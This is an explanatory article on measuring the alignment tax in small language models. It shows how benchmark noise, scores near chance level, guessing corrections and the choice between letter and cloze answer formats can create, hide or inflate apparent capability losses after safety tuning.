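# Why benchmark noise and near-chance scores undermine alignment-tax estimates for small language models

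## What an alignment tax is and how it is measured

An alignment tax is the capability a language model loses when its developers train it to be safe or to follow human preferences. Researchers usually estimate it by giving the model a standard test before and after this training and treating the drop in score as the loss. This may be good enough when the score drops by ten or twenty points. But in models of about 1 to 3 billion parameters, the drop is often a point or two, which can have several causes other than a change in the model's ability.

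### The models and the training

A language model starts out as a pretrained model, a network that has learned to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. Its size is usually measured by its number of parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what it has learned, so a "1.5B" model has 1.5 billion parameters. A pretrained model continues the text it is given, and it may continue a harmful request as readily as a harmless one.

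Safety tuning is further training that teaches a language model to refuse harmful requests or to match human preferences. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers train the model on example answers people have written. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rank the model's answers, a separate reward model learns to predict those rankings, and the language model learns to produce answers the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses no separate reward model and trains the language model directly on people's preferences, making the answers they preferred more likely relative to the ones they rejected.

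All of these methods involve random choices, such as the order in which the model sees its training examples. The computer generates these choices from a number called the random seed. Two training runs that differ only in their seed produce slightly different models, with slightly different scores.

### Where the term comes from

Wiktionary traces the phrase *alignment tax* to a 2019 talk by the computer scientist Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to the AI researcher and writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Christiano used it broadly to mean "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment". The Effective Altruism Forum's topic page also defines it broadly, as any additional cost of making AI aligned, and gives "safety tax" as a synonym.

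In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike separates the costs that this definition lumps together. Development taxes are the researchers' time, the computing and the payments for human feedback. Time-to-deployment taxes are the months between a pretrained model and one that is aligned enough to release. A performance tax is a loss of ability: if the pretrained model has performance Z on some capability and the aligned model has a lower performance Z′, there is a performance tax on that capability. Only this last kind is at issue here. Written as a difference of scores, it is

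$$\Delta = S_{\text{after}} - S_{\text{before}}$$

so that a loss comes out negative. Nothing in the formula prevents a positive result, and Leike notes that alignment training has sometimes raised benchmark scores, which amounts to a negative tax. Leike also proposes converting the loss into computing cost. If the aligned model has to write two answers and keep the better one in order to recover its old performance, the tax is 100%. The conversion still needs a measurement of Z and Z′, however, and it inherits whatever is wrong with them.

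The narrower usage was in print by 2021, when *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues) compared the test scores of models of several sizes with and without a prompt that made them behave as polite, helpful assistants. The best-known case came a few months later.

### InstructGPT

OpenAI made the InstructGPT models by tuning GPT-3 with SFT and then RLHF. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the procedure at 1.3B, 6B and 175B parameters. About 40 contractors wrote demonstrations and ranked outputs. The contractors preferred the answers of the 1.3B InstructGPT to those of the untuned 175B GPT-3.

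Scores fell on public language benchmarks, though. Ouyang and colleagues single out regressions on SQuAD (questions about a passage), DROP (passage questions that need some counting or arithmetic), HellaSwag (picking the sensible continuation of a short description) and French-to-English translation. They call this an example of an alignment tax, and they worry that people might not adopt a method with a high tax because it would give them a reason to use the unaligned model.

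To remedy this, they mixed ordinary pretraining text back into the RLHF stage. The table gives scores for the smallest and largest models when each prompt included a few solved examples. Each cell lists the scores for untuned GPT-3, RLHF alone, and RLHF with pretraining text, in that order.

| Test and measure | 1.3B | 175B |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD v2 (F1, word overlap with the correct answer) | 58.9 → 48.1 → 58.3 | 69.8 → 52.0 → 69.9 |
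| DROP (F1) | 25.4 → 21.6 → 23.9 | 35.3 → 27.8 → 33.3 |
| HellaSwag (% correct) | 55.0 → 53.0 → 55.9 | 79.1 → 75.9 → 82.0 |
| French to English (BLEU, phrase overlap with a reference translation) | 31.4 → 21.7 → 27.7 | 39.9 → 26.6 → 36.8 |

The mixing recovered almost all of the lost performance on SQuAD at both sizes, raised HellaSwag above its starting point, and left part of the loss in DROP and translation. Ouyang and colleagues also raised the penalty for drifting away from the original model to 100 times its default value on the 1.3B model, but the regressions remained.

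RLHF alone lowered the 175B model's scores by more points than the 1.3B model's on all four tests, so the original example does not support the idea that small models have a larger alignment tax. The example also uses different measures, so a ten-point fall in F1 cannot be compared directly with a two-point fall in percent correct.

The same results include the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a model can identify the noun a pronoun refers to. The version used here has 104 questions. Without solved examples in the prompt, the final tuned model scored 12.5 points above GPT-3 at 1.3B (thirteen more correct answers), 4.8 points below it at 6B (five fewer) and 0.9 points below it at 175B (one fewer). These differences are not enough to conclude that RLHF made the 1.3B model much better at resolving pronouns and the 6B model somewhat worse. A loss of similar size on a similar test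 calls for the same caution.

### The tests

Most later estimates for small models rest on a handful of benchmarks. Chance level is the expected score of a model that guesses.

| Test | What it asks | Questions usually scored | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exam questions in 57 subjects, four options | 14,079 | 25% |
| ARC-Challenge | School science, usually four options | 1,172 | about 25% |
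| HellaSwag | The most sensible of four continuations | 10,042 | 25% |
| PIQA | The better of two ways to do an everyday physical task | 1,838 | 50% |
| GSM8K | School arithmetic word problems, free answer | 1,319 | about 0% |

MMLU is the broadest of these benchmarks. In *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) collected 15,908 questions, ranging from elementary mathematics to professional law and medicine, and used most of them as the test set. They estimated expert accuracy at about 90%, while crowdworkers without special training got 34.5%. GPT-3 models with 2.7B, 6.7B and 13B parameters scored 25.9%, 24.9% and 26.0%, no better than guessing, while the 175B model scored 43.9%.

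ARC-Challenge is hard by design. Clark, Cowhey and colleagues (2018, *Think you have Solved Question Answering?*) started with 7,787 science questions written for pupils aged roughly 8 to 13. For the Challenge set, they kept only the 2,590 that both a text-search program and a word-association program got wrong. A few of these have three or five options instead of four, so random guessing scores about 25% rather than exactly 25%.

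Unlike the other benchmarks, GSM8K has no answer options. The model must write out a number, so guessing yields a score near zero, but the scoring program must also find that number in the model's output.

The tester must also choose a format for multiple-choice questions. In the letter format, the prompt lists the options as A, B, C and D, and the model's answer is the letter to which it assigns the highest probability. In the cloze format, the tester scores the text of each option separately as a continuation of the question, and the most likely text counts as the model's answer. Hendrycks and colleagues used the letter format for MMLU. Both formats are common, and researchers do not always report which one they used.

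### What goes into a change in score

A benchmark score reflects what the model can do, but it also reflects how the test poses and marks its questions, and a certain amount of luck. The difference between two scores therefore has three parts:

**measured change = true change + change in instrument error + random error**

The true change is the change in the knowledge or reasoning that the test is meant to measure, and only this change should be called an alignment tax. Instrument error is the part of a score that comes from how the questions are posed and the answers are marked. Random error comes from chance differences in which questions are in the test and which seed is used in training.

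The equation adapts one that Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) used in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*. They studied quantization rather than safety tuning. Quantization stores a model's parameters at lower precision to save memory. In both cases, researchers test a small model, alter it, test it again, and attribute the difference to the alteration. Their version of the equation has only the first two terms on the right, and they deal with chance through significance tests.

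Even a large measurement error can have little effect on an alignment-tax estimate if the error is the same before and after alignment. Askell and colleagues found that formatting details changed scores on LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word, much more than their alignment prompt did. Researchers can still compare scores with and without the prompt if they keep the formatting fixed and it affects both versions of the model equally.

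A little algebra shows why, and where the protection ends. Suppose a model knows the answers to a share $k$ of the questions. The test marks it right with probability $s$ on a question it knows and with probability $g$ on a question it does not know; for a pure guess among four options, $g$ is 0.25. The expected score is

$$m = s\,k + g\,(1-k)$$

If $s$ and $g$ stay the same through the tuning, the change in the expected score is

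$$m_{\text{after}} - m_{\text{before}} = (s-g)\,(k_{\text{after}} - k_{\text{before}})$$

For any informative test, $s$ is larger than $g$ and the multiplier lies between 0 and 1, so the expected score changes in the same direction as knowledge. Constant error cannot create a loss or turn a gain into one, but it can shrink a loss, sometimes until nobody would notice it. With perfect marking and four options, a real loss of 4 points in $k$ lowers the expected score by 3 points. If the model knows the answer but seldom gives it in the required form, with $s$ at 0.35 for example, the same loss lowers the expected score by 0.4 points.

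If the tuning changes $s$ or $g$, two further terms appear:

$$(s_{\text{after}} - s_{\text{before}})\,k_{\text{after}} + (g_{\text{after}} - g_{\text{before}})\,(1-k_{\text{after}})$$

A model's benchmark score can fall without any change in what it knows. Suppose a model knows 12% of the answers on a four-option test, both before and after tuning, and guesses at random on the rest. Let $s$ be the probability that it picks the right letter when it knows the answer. If tuning disturbs how the model picks a letter and $s$ falls from 0.60 to 0.35, its expected score drops from 29.2 to 26.2. An evaluator who sees only the two scores would report an alignment tax of 3 points, even though the model has forgotten nothing.

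Abbas and colleagues worked out this algebra for programs that detect refusals, whose outputs human readers can check. Multiple-choice tests cannot be checked this way, because nobody has a list of which questions the model can answer without guessing, and $k$, $s$ and $g$ cannot be read off a score. A researcher can instead pose the same questions in different ways and see whether the change persists.

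In these experiments, the measured effect of quantization often depended on how the test was presented and scored. SmolLM2-1.7B, for example, took a 2,000-item test of choosing a correct answer over a made-up one, before and after quantization. Its accuracy rose by 9.8 points under a cloze rule that averages the log-probabilities of an option's words, rose by 0.8 under a cloze rule that adds them up, and fell by 13.6 in the letter format. The model and the quantization were the same in all three comparisons. The 9.8-point rise and the 13.6-point fall were both statistically significant, so chance in the selection of questions is a poor explanation for them.

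### An invented case

Consider an invented model with 1.5 billion parameters. Its developers safety-tune it once, with one seed, and test it before and after.

| Test (invented scores, %) | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, letter format | 27.4 | 25.9 | −1.5 |
| MMLU, cloze format | 35.2 | 35.0 | −0.2 |
| ARC-Challenge, cloze format, 1,172 questions | 41.0 | 39.6 | −1.4 |

On the same MMLU questions, this model shows an alignment tax of 1.5 points in the letter format and almost none in the cloze format. The drop on ARC-Challenge seems to support the larger estimate, but it comes to only about 16 questions. Averaging the three changes gives a loss of 1.0 point, but that average mixes two formats and counts MMLU twice. These results leave it unclear what, if anything, the model lost.

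## What scores near the guessing level can show

The hypothetical 1.5B model scored 27.4% on MMLU before safety tuning, while random guessing would score about 25%. So at most 2.4 points of the score reflected knowledge, and tuning appeared to remove 1.5 of them. That loss could be small or very large, depending on how much knowledge the 2.4 points represent.

### The guessing model

Suppose a model knows a share $k$ of the answers, guesses blindly on the rest, and loses no marks to faulty marking. In the earlier formula for an expected score, $s$ is then 1 and $g$ is the chance level $c$, which is one divided by the number of options. The formula becomes

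$$\text{score} = k + c\,(1-k) = c + (1-c)\,k$$

Knowledge can move the score only between $c$ and 100%. Each point of knowledge adds half a point to the score on a two-option test, three quarters of a point on a four-option test, and nine tenths of a point on a ten-option test.

Now let two models each forget half of what they know, on a four-option test:

| Share known, before → after | Score, before → after | Change in score |
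|---|---|---|
| 4% → 2% | 28.0 → 26.5 | −1.5 |
| 50% → 25% | 62.5 → 43.75 | −18.75 |

The second loss is obvious, but the first is small enough to be mistaken for noise. Even if the first model forgot everything, its score would fall by only 3 points, from 28% to the 25% expected from guessing. Statisticians call this a floor effect. A drop of a point or two from 28% is therefore very weak evidence that the alignment tax was small. The floor effect also distorts comparisons between model sizes. If the first row were a 1B model and the second a 7B model, the smaller model's tax would appear to be about a twelfth of the larger one's, although both lost the same proportion of their score above the guessing level.

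Direct evidence from 7B models shows that scores near the guessing level can stay almost flat while ability changes. In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained ten 7B models that differed only in their initial seed, saving 21 checkpoints of each over 210 billion tokens. HellaSwag scores rose almost perfectly in step with training (a rank correlation of 0.99). On MMLU in the letter format, the correlation was 0.09, and the models finished at an average of 25.9%. The same MMLU questions in the cloze format gave a correlation of 0.95 and a final average of 37.5%. The models were therefore learning something relevant to MMLU throughout training, even though their letter-format scores barely changed. Scores like these could easily fail to reflect some forgetting too.

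### Correcting for guessing

Solving the guessing model for $k$ gives the above-chance share:

$$k = \frac{\text{score} - c}{1-c}$$

Examiners have long used the same correction in another form. Frary's *Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests (Correction for Guessing)* describes it as subtracting a proportion of the wrong answers from the right ones. With four options, the proportion is one third, so a candidate with 28 right and 72 wrong out of 100 gets 28 − 72/3 = 4, which matches the 4% in the table above.

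The correction puts tests with different chance levels on one scale. In *Gamayun's Path to Multilingual Mastery*, Podolskiy, Molokov and colleagues (2025) compared their own 1.5B model with seven others of similar size. One of these, EuroLLM-1.7B, scored 57.8% on WinoGrande (a two-option test of what a sentence refers to), 44.8% on Social IQa (three-option questions about everyday social situations) and 35.9% on ARC-Challenge. The above-chance share is between 14% and 18% on all three tests, even though the raw scores differ widely.

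Applied to the invented model's two MMLU results, the correction gives this:

| Format | Score, before → after | Above-chance share, before → after | Apparent loss of knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | 27.4 → 25.9 | 3.2% → 1.2% | 62.5% |
| Cloze | 35.2 → 35.0 | 13.6% → 13.3% | 2.0% |

The last column is the fall in the above-chance share divided by its starting value. Judged by the letter format, safety tuning destroyed most of what the model knew about these subjects, but judged by the cloze format, it destroyed almost nothing. The drops in raw score differed by only 1.3 points.

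In letter-format tests by Podolskiy and colleagues, the pretrained version of OLMo 2 1B scored 42.6% on MMLU and the tuned version scored 41.2%. This 1.4-point drop is nearly the same as the invented model's 1.5, but it is only 8% of the above-chance share because OLMo 2 started almost 18 points above chance.

### Dividing by a number near zero

Dividing by $1-c$ does no harm, since $c$ is a constant. The trouble begins when a researcher divides the new above-chance share by the old one, because the old one is itself an uncertain measurement. Write $R$ for the share of its knowledge that the model keeps:

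$$R = \frac{S_{\text{after}} - c}{S_{\text{before}} - c}$$

If each score carries an independent error of typical size $\sigma$, the typical error in $R$ is roughly

$$\frac{\sigma}{S_{\text{before}} - c}\,\sqrt{1+R^2}$$

The error in the score stays about the same as a model approaches chance, but the margin it is divided by shrinks. Take $\sigma$ as 0.4 points, about the standard error that comes from the limited number of questions in the full MMLU test. For a model that has truly lost half its knowledge, the estimate behaves as follows:

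| Score before tuning (chance 25%) | Margin over chance | Estimated loss, with typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 62.5% | 37.5 points | 50% ± 1 |
| 35% | 10 points | 50% ± 4 |
| 30% | 5 points | 50% ± 9 |
| 27% | 2 points | 50% ± 22 |
| 26% | 1 point | 50% ± 45 |

For the invented model, the same formula gives a typical error of about 18 percentage points on the 62.5% loss and about 5 on the 2% loss. The 62.5% figure is therefore very imprecise, but this imprecision probably doesn't explain the whole disagreement between the formats, which is a reason to suspect that the formats themselves contribute to it.

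The approximation fails closer to the guessing level, where the starting score can fall below chance. In letter-format tests by Podolskiy and colleagues, the pretrained version of Google's Gemma 3 1B scored 23.0% on MMLU and the tuned version scored 39.8%. The corrected shares are −2.7% and 19.7%. The ratio of the tuned share to the pretrained share is about −7, which is meaningless as a share of knowledge kept.

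Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, found the same kind of failure in a different correction, which divides a correlation by an estimate of how reliable the measurements are. It returned impossible correlations, greater than 1 in size, for 70 of 100 image categories. The largest was about 24,000. They proved that the correction's mean squared error is infinite when the estimate in the denominator can fall arbitrarily close to zero, even if the numerator and denominator come from separate training runs. The proof does not strictly cover benchmark scores, which move in steps of one question, but the practical danger is much the same. Their remedy, which also applies at least in part, is to use the correction only when the denominator is significantly above zero. For an alignment tax, that would mean reporting a percentage of knowledge lost only if the starting score clearly beats chance.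 The plain difference between above-chance shares (2.0 points in the letter format and 0.3 in the cloze format) is still safe to report.

### Where the guessing model is wrong

So far a model has either known an answer or guessed blindly. Real models, like real pupils, do a good deal in between.

The first complication is partial knowledge. A model that can rule out one of four options has a one-in-three chance on that question instead of one in four, which is worth 8.3 points per 100 such questions. The invented model could therefore score 2.4 points above chance either by identifying the right answer outright on 3.2% of the questions and guessing on the rest, or by identifying none outright and eliminating one option on about 29%. Formula scoring addresses this in its instructions. According to Frary, examinees should skip a question only when their answer would be a sheer guess. The usual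 scoring of language models has no option to skip, so it counts blind and informed guesses in the same total. The above-chance share is then better read as an index of performance than as a count of known answers.

Attractive wrong options have the opposite effect. If a question's wrong answers reflect a common misconception, a model that can't solve it will do worse than chance. This is likely in ARC-Challenge, because Clark and colleagues kept only questions that two simple programs had got wrong, and a weak language model may well choose some of the same wrong answers. Suppose a model guesses correctly on 20% of the questions it can't solve, instead of 25%. A score of 26% then means it can solve 7.5% of the questions, while the standard correction gives 1.3%. If the model lost the ability to solve half of those questions, its score would fall to 23%, and the correction would give a negative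 figure.

The answer key can also create a loss. A model that always picks the same letter scores exactly that letter's share of the key. *A Night at the LLM Zoo* (2026) reports a nearly pure example in 435 models of 51 and 124 million parameters, far smaller than the ones at issue here. Each was tested on 2,000 MMLU questions, and their accuracy took ten or fewer distinct values, all within five questions of 24.2%. The models assigned different probabilities to the letters, but the same letter kept ranking highest. Their scores therefore measured which letter they favoured and how often that letter was correct.

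Suppose that 27% of a test's correct answers are D and 23% are A. If safety tuning switches a model from always answering D to always answering A, its score drops by 4 points, even though it knew nothing to begin with. In *OLMES*, a proposed standard for testing language models, Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) argue that common benchmarks are balanced enough for a one-letter model to do little better than random. That is reasonable for ranking models that differ by ten points, but measuring an alignment tax of one point requires a much more even answer key. Some tests are also far from balanced. They report that OLMo-1B scored 37.9% in the letter format on 1,000 questions from BoolQ, a yes/no reading test with a nominal chance level of 50%. A strong preference for the less common answer can explain this 12-point shortfall, which is too large to be plausibly due to bad luck.

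A more elaborate correction, for people who take the same test before and after a course, tracks each question separately and estimates how many answers moved from guessed to known. But the version described on RDocumentation, a reference site for statistical software, assumes that no answers move from known to guessed. An alignment tax consists of those moves, so the method would rule it out in advance. An analyst could in principle drop the assumption, but would then need to know how the guesses on the two tests are related, and a lightly tuned model probably repeats many of its old guesses.

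### Averages that dilute a loss

Researchers often report one average over several benchmarks. Any benchmarks on which the model scores at chance add almost nothing to the measured loss, but they still count in full when the total is divided by the number of benchmarks.

Suppose safety tuning makes a model forget a fifth of what it knows on each of four tests, all with four options. Before tuning, it knew 50%, 20%, 2% and 1% of the answers and guessed the rest. Its scores fall by 7.5, 3.0, 0.3 and 0.15 points. The average loss is 5.25 points on the first two tests and 2.7 on all four. Including the last two tests, which could not detect the loss, roughly halves the average. Those tests also bring in their own random error, and scoring near the guessing level does not reduce it.

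*Similar Models Learn Differently* (Lu, Tang and Cavallaro, 2026) shows the second effect more clearly than the first. Lu and colleagues made several copies of an early OLMo 2 1B checkpoint, taken at about 49 billion tokens of pretraining. They trained one copy on 500 million more tokens of ordinary web text and another on safety text (harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers and critiques of them). Both copies then went through the same instruction tuning and preference training, with three seeds. The safety copy scored about 0.9 points lower on the average of MMLU, HellaSwag, ARC-Challenge and WinoGrande, which Lu and colleagues describe as a small loss of capability.

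On MMLU, however, both copies scored at chance, with 25.2% for the safety copy and 25.8% for the web copy, so the test may have measured nothing. Leaving it out raises the average gap only slightly, from 0.9 points to about 1.0, because the MMLU difference happened to go in the same direction as the others. If the same 0.6-point difference had gone the other way, which is quite possible when two models are guessing, the four-test average would have been 0.6 points, a third lower than reported.

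### Which small models are still near chance

Many recent small models now score above chance on the older tests. The next table gives scores that Podolskiy and colleagues measured for tuned models, with the above-chance share in brackets. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question, so its chance level is about 10%, or slightly more because some questions have fewer options.

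| Tuned model | MMLU (chance 25%) | MMLU-Pro (chance about 10%) | ARC-Challenge (chance about 25%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 39.8 (20%) | 15.2 (6%) | 35.5 (14%) |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 45.6 (27%) | 19.6 (11%) | 35.4 (14%) |
| OLMo 2 1B | 41.2 (22%) | 16.5 (7%) | 40.8 (21%) |
| Gamayun 1.5B | 46.4 (29%) | 24.9 (17%) | 42.5 (23%) |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 59.7 (46%) | 28.6 (21%) | 43.3 (24%) |
| EuroLLM 1.7B | 28.3 (4%) | 10.9 (1%) | 35.9 (15%) |
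| SmolLM2 1.7B | 49.2 (32%) | 20.5 (12%) | 38.7 (18%) |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 60.2 (47%) | 32.1 (25%) | 40.1 (20%) |

On MMLU, only EuroLLM scores close to the guessing level. Qwen3 1.7B scores 35 points above it, so a substantial loss of knowledge should noticeably lower its score. On MMLU-Pro, EuroLLM is at chance, and Gemma 3 1B and OLMo 2 1B are only 5 to 7 points above it. If OLMo 2 1B lost a tenth of its points above chance on MMLU-Pro, its score would fall by about 0.65 points.

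ARC-Challenge used to be harder for models of this size. *Arkios* (2026), which describes a small English and Nepali model, lists earlier scores of 26% for Pythia-1.4B, 30% for TinyLlama-1.1B and 31% for OLMo-1B. On the same length-adjusted measure, the Arkios model scored 36.6% with no solved examples in the prompt and 41.7% with 25. Its developers attribute part of that lead to training text that resembles school science. Whether a model scores near the guessing level can also depend on the test's format. Gu and colleagues found that TinyLlama-1.1B scored 26.4% on ARC-Challenge in the letter format and 38.1% in the cloze format.

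The table covers tuned models, but an alignment-tax study may start from an untuned one, which scores closer to the guessing level. Gemma 3 1B scored 23.0%, and the pretrained Llama 3.2 1B scored 31.2% on letter-format MMLU, 14 points below its tuned version. Podolskiy and colleagues attribute gains like this mainly to practice with the format. A gain that large could mask a real loss of knowledge, and the before-and-after difference would then be a negative tax.

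Models that researchers pretrain themselves often score lower, because they see far less text. In *Meta-rater* (2025), which compares ways of choosing pretraining data, every 1.3B model scored near 25% on MMLU. The scores of Qwen3, SmolLM2 and others show that models below 7B no longer score this low as a general rule, although the paper says they typically do, whatever the training method. The amount of training seems to matter more than size alone. The early OLMo 2 1B checkpoint was at chance after about 49 billion tokens, while the finished pretrained model reached 42.6% after 4 trillion.

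Even well-trained models can still score near the guessing level on harder tests. GPQA asks graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry, each with four options, so guessing scores 25% on average. Its most-used subset, Diamond, has only 198 questions, and luck alone moves a guesser's score by about 3 points in either direction. A small model would need to score roughly 31% on Diamond before anyone could be reasonably sure it was doing more than guessing, let alone that safety tuning had made it worse.

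Guessing earns almost nothing on GSM8K, so a model's score falls by the full share of problems it can no longer solve. But the score can't fall by more than its starting value. EuroLLM-1.7B solved 16.2% of the problems, so losing half of those would lower its score by a visible 8 points. The 7B models that Madaan and colleagues trained solved 4.1%, so the same proportional loss would lower their score by only about 2 points.

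## Letter answers and cloze scoring in small models

The invented 1.5B model lost 1.5 points on MMLU in the letter format and 0.2 points in the cloze format, on the same questions. The losses can differ like this because the two formats are scored using different probabilities from the model.

### One question in both formats

Gu and colleagues illustrate the formats with a question from ARC-Easy, the set of school science questions left after Clark and colleagues selected ARC-Challenge. The question is "Earth's core is primarily composed of which of the following materials?" The options are basalt, iron, magma and quartz, and the answer is iron.

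In the letter format, the prompt contains the question, the four options labelled A to D, and the word "Answer:". The model processes this text once and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The tester compares only the probabilities of the four letters and takes the likeliest as the model's answer. The model gets the mark if that letter is B, the correct option.

In the cloze format, the prompt contains the question and "Answer:" but no options. The tester adds one option, such as "iron", to the end and records the probability the model assigns to it, then does the same for the other three. If an option has several tokens, the tester multiplies their probabilities together. The option with the highest probability counts as the model's answer. Because the options never appear together in a prompt, the model can't compare them directly, and a four-option question takes four runs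 instead of one.

Here are some invented probabilities for a small model:

| Option | Letter format: probability of the letter | Cloze format: probability of the word |
|---|---|---|
| A. basalt | 9% | 1% |
| B. iron | 7% | 12% |
| C. magma | 4% | 8% |
| D. quartz | 3% | 0.5% |

This model answers "basalt" in the letter format and "iron" in the cloze format. In the letter format, the four letters together have only 23% of the probability. The tester ignores the other 77%, which belongs to tokens that aren't valid answers.

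### Length and the four cloze scores

The cloze comparison is reasonably fair here because all four options are single short words. But option lengths vary in an ARC-Challenge question about which skin surface produces the most heat when someone rubs his hands together. The options include "dry palms" (the right answer) and "palms covered with lotion". Each extra token multiplies an option's probability by a number below 1, so a longer option tends to score lower even when it is an equally good answer.

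Testers therefore adjust the probabilities, and Gu and colleagues compare four ways to do this. In the table, $a$ is the answer, $q$ is the prompt with the question, and $u$ is a prompt containing only "Answer:". The numbers are invented, and each word counts as one token. Without the question, the model gives the two options log-probabilities of −14 and −16.

| Normalisation | Score | "dry palms" | "palms covered with lotion" | Winner |
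|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $\ln P(a \mid q)$ | −9.0 | −12.0 | dry palms |
| Per token | $\ln P(a \mid q)$ / number of tokens | −4.5 | −3.0 | lotion |
| Per character | $\ln P(a \mid q)$ / number of characters | −0.90 | −0.46 | lotion |
| Relative to no question | $\ln P(a \mid q) - \ln P(a \mid u)$ | 5.0 | 4.0 | dry palms |

The same model is right under two scoring rules and wrong under the other two. Averaging over tokens or characters removes the penalty for length but can favour long phrases, because their later words are often easy to predict from the earlier ones. The last rule measures how much the question raises the probability of the answer. This helps when the right answer is an unusual phrase, such as "whirlpool bath" where most people would write "bathtub".

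No rule is best on every test. On OpenBookQA, a set of 500 elementary science questions with four options, Pythia-1B scored 20.2% without normalisation, 28.6% per character, 30.4% per token and 40.4% relative to the answer's probability without the question. On HellaSwag, OLMo-1B scored 65.2% per character but only 49.8% with the no-question rule. Gu and colleagues found that some models did better on BoolQ's yes/no questions with the per-character rule, which they attributed to "yes" having one more letter than "no". A cloze score therefore means little unless the rule is reported with it. Published ARC-Challenge scores for Llama 2 7B ranged from 43.2% to 53.7% because testers made different choices about normalisation, format and solved examples.

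### Knowing an answer and naming its letter

To answer correctly in the letter format, a model must identify iron as the answer, connect it with the label B, and give B the highest probability of the four letters. Training on ordinary text gives a model much more practice at continuing sentences than at answering with letters.

In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering*, Robinson, Rytting and Wingate (2023) named the second step symbol binding. They showed GPT-3 a question with the options pizza, lollipop and French beans, in that order, and it chose A. When they reversed the order, it chose A again, which now meant French beans.

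They measured the skill by putting the same question to a model with its options in every possible order, which makes 24 orders for four options. The score is the share of orders in which the model picks its most frequent answer, whatever letter that answer carries. A model that always picks A gets 25%, because each option comes first in a quarter of the orders. A model that picks the same answer in every order gets 100%, even if that answer is wrong.

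On 100 OpenBookQA questions, the 1.5B GPT-2 scored close to the 25% baseline. Codex and the largest InstructGPT, which OpenAI made by training GPT-3 further, scored highest, and GPT-3 reached about half their level. The accuracy scores show how much this matters when comparing a model before and after tuning. With its best cloze rule, GPT-3 scored 57.4% on OpenBookQA and InstructGPT scored 58.4%. In the letter format, GPT-3 scored 41.4% and InstructGPT 77.4%. Tuning therefore appeared to add 1 point in the cloze format and 36 in the letter format. On the two other tests Robinson and colleagues used for this comparison, the best cloze scores rose by 6 and 10 points and the letter scores by 27 and 39. These models are far larger than 3B, but the measured gain can depend on the format in the same way at any size where tuning teaches a model to use letters.

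A model without symbol binding is no more likely to name the right letter when it knows the answer than when it doesn't, so $s$ equals $g$ in the earlier formula for an expected score. The multiplier $s-g$ is then zero, and the expected letter score stays the same no matter how much the model forgets.

### Fifteen models in both formats

The OLMES study shows how common this was in 2024. Gu and colleagues tested 15 pretrained models with 1 to 70 billion parameters on ten multiple-choice tests in both formats, with five solved examples in each prompt. Four models had between 1 and 2 billion. Each cell gives the letter score, then the cloze score.

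| Test (chance level) | Pythia-1B | OLMo-1B | TinyLlama-1.1B | StableLM2-1.6B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (about 25%) | 24.0 / 63.4 | 25.4 / 68.3 | 24.3 / 69.5 | 69.6 / 75.3 |
| ARC-Challenge (about 25%) | 24.1 / 31.4 | 25.3 / 38.6 | 26.4 / 38.1 | 50.6 / 47.3 |
| MMLU (25%) | 26.5 / 31.1 | 26.6 / 33.4 | 26.2 / 33.6 | 40.4 / 37.1 |
| OpenBookQA (25%) | 26.0 / 40.4 | 28.0 / 47.6 | 25.6 / 45.0 | 56.6 / 51.0 |
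| HellaSwag (25%) | 23.6 / 48.0 | 24.6 / 65.2 | 26.2 / 60.8 | 52.4 / 70.3 |
| PIQA (50%) | 52.2 / 68.9 | 50.6 / 74.1 | 50.2 / 71.7 | 62.8 / 75.6 |

The first three models got about two thirds of ARC-Easy right in the cloze format but scored near chance in the letter format. If we use the above-chance share of the cloze score to estimate $k$, OLMo-1B knew about 58% of the answers, and its letter score implies a multiplier of less than 0.01. Losing 10 points of knowledge would then lower its letter score by less than a tenth of a point. The same estimate for StableLM2-1.6B gives a multiplier of about 0.66, so the same loss would lower its letter score by 6.6 points. These figures are rough because cloze scores are also an imperfect measure of knowledge, but the difference between the two models is far too large for that to explain.

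Model size doesn't explain the difference well. On ARC-Challenge, eight of the nine models with the lowest overall results scored between 24% and 28% with letters and between 31% and 50% with cloze. Five of those eight had around 7 billion parameters. The ninth model, StableLM2-1.6B, was much smaller than those five but could answer with letters.

Training seems to matter more. Gu and colleagues tracked OLMo-7B-0424's MMLU scores during pretraining. Early on, its cloze score rose while its letter score stayed at chance. The letter score began to climb at around 400 billion tokens and ended at 54.4% on the full test, compared with 42.4% for cloze. An earlier version, OLMo-7B, had finished at 28.3% with letters and 40.5% with cloze, so the newer version scored about 26 points higher with letters but only about 2 points higher with cloze. Much of the 26-point gain probably came from learning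 to use the letters, though some may reflect knowledge that cloze scoring didn't capture. The 400 billion figure comes from one model and one mixture of training text, so it shouldn't be applied to a 1B model trained on something else.

Large models can score much worse with cloze than with letters. Llama3-70B scored 93.7% on ARC-Challenge with letters and 69.0% with cloze. In cloze scoring the model does not see the options, but some questions require comparing them, such as those that include "none of the above" or have several true answers of which one is best.

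### Models that favour one letter

A model that cannot connect letters with content often has a fixed preference for one letter. *A Study on Large Language Models' Limitations in Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (Khatun and Brown, 2024) tested 26 open models on 885 statements, including facts, misconceptions and conspiracy theories. The models were asked whether each statement was true, and the options were yes, no, unsure, and prefer not to answer. "Yes" was correct for only 149 statements (17%), but 17 of the models chose A, the label for "yes", almost every time. When Khatun and Brown shuffled the options, most of these models kept choosing A even though it no longer meant "yes".

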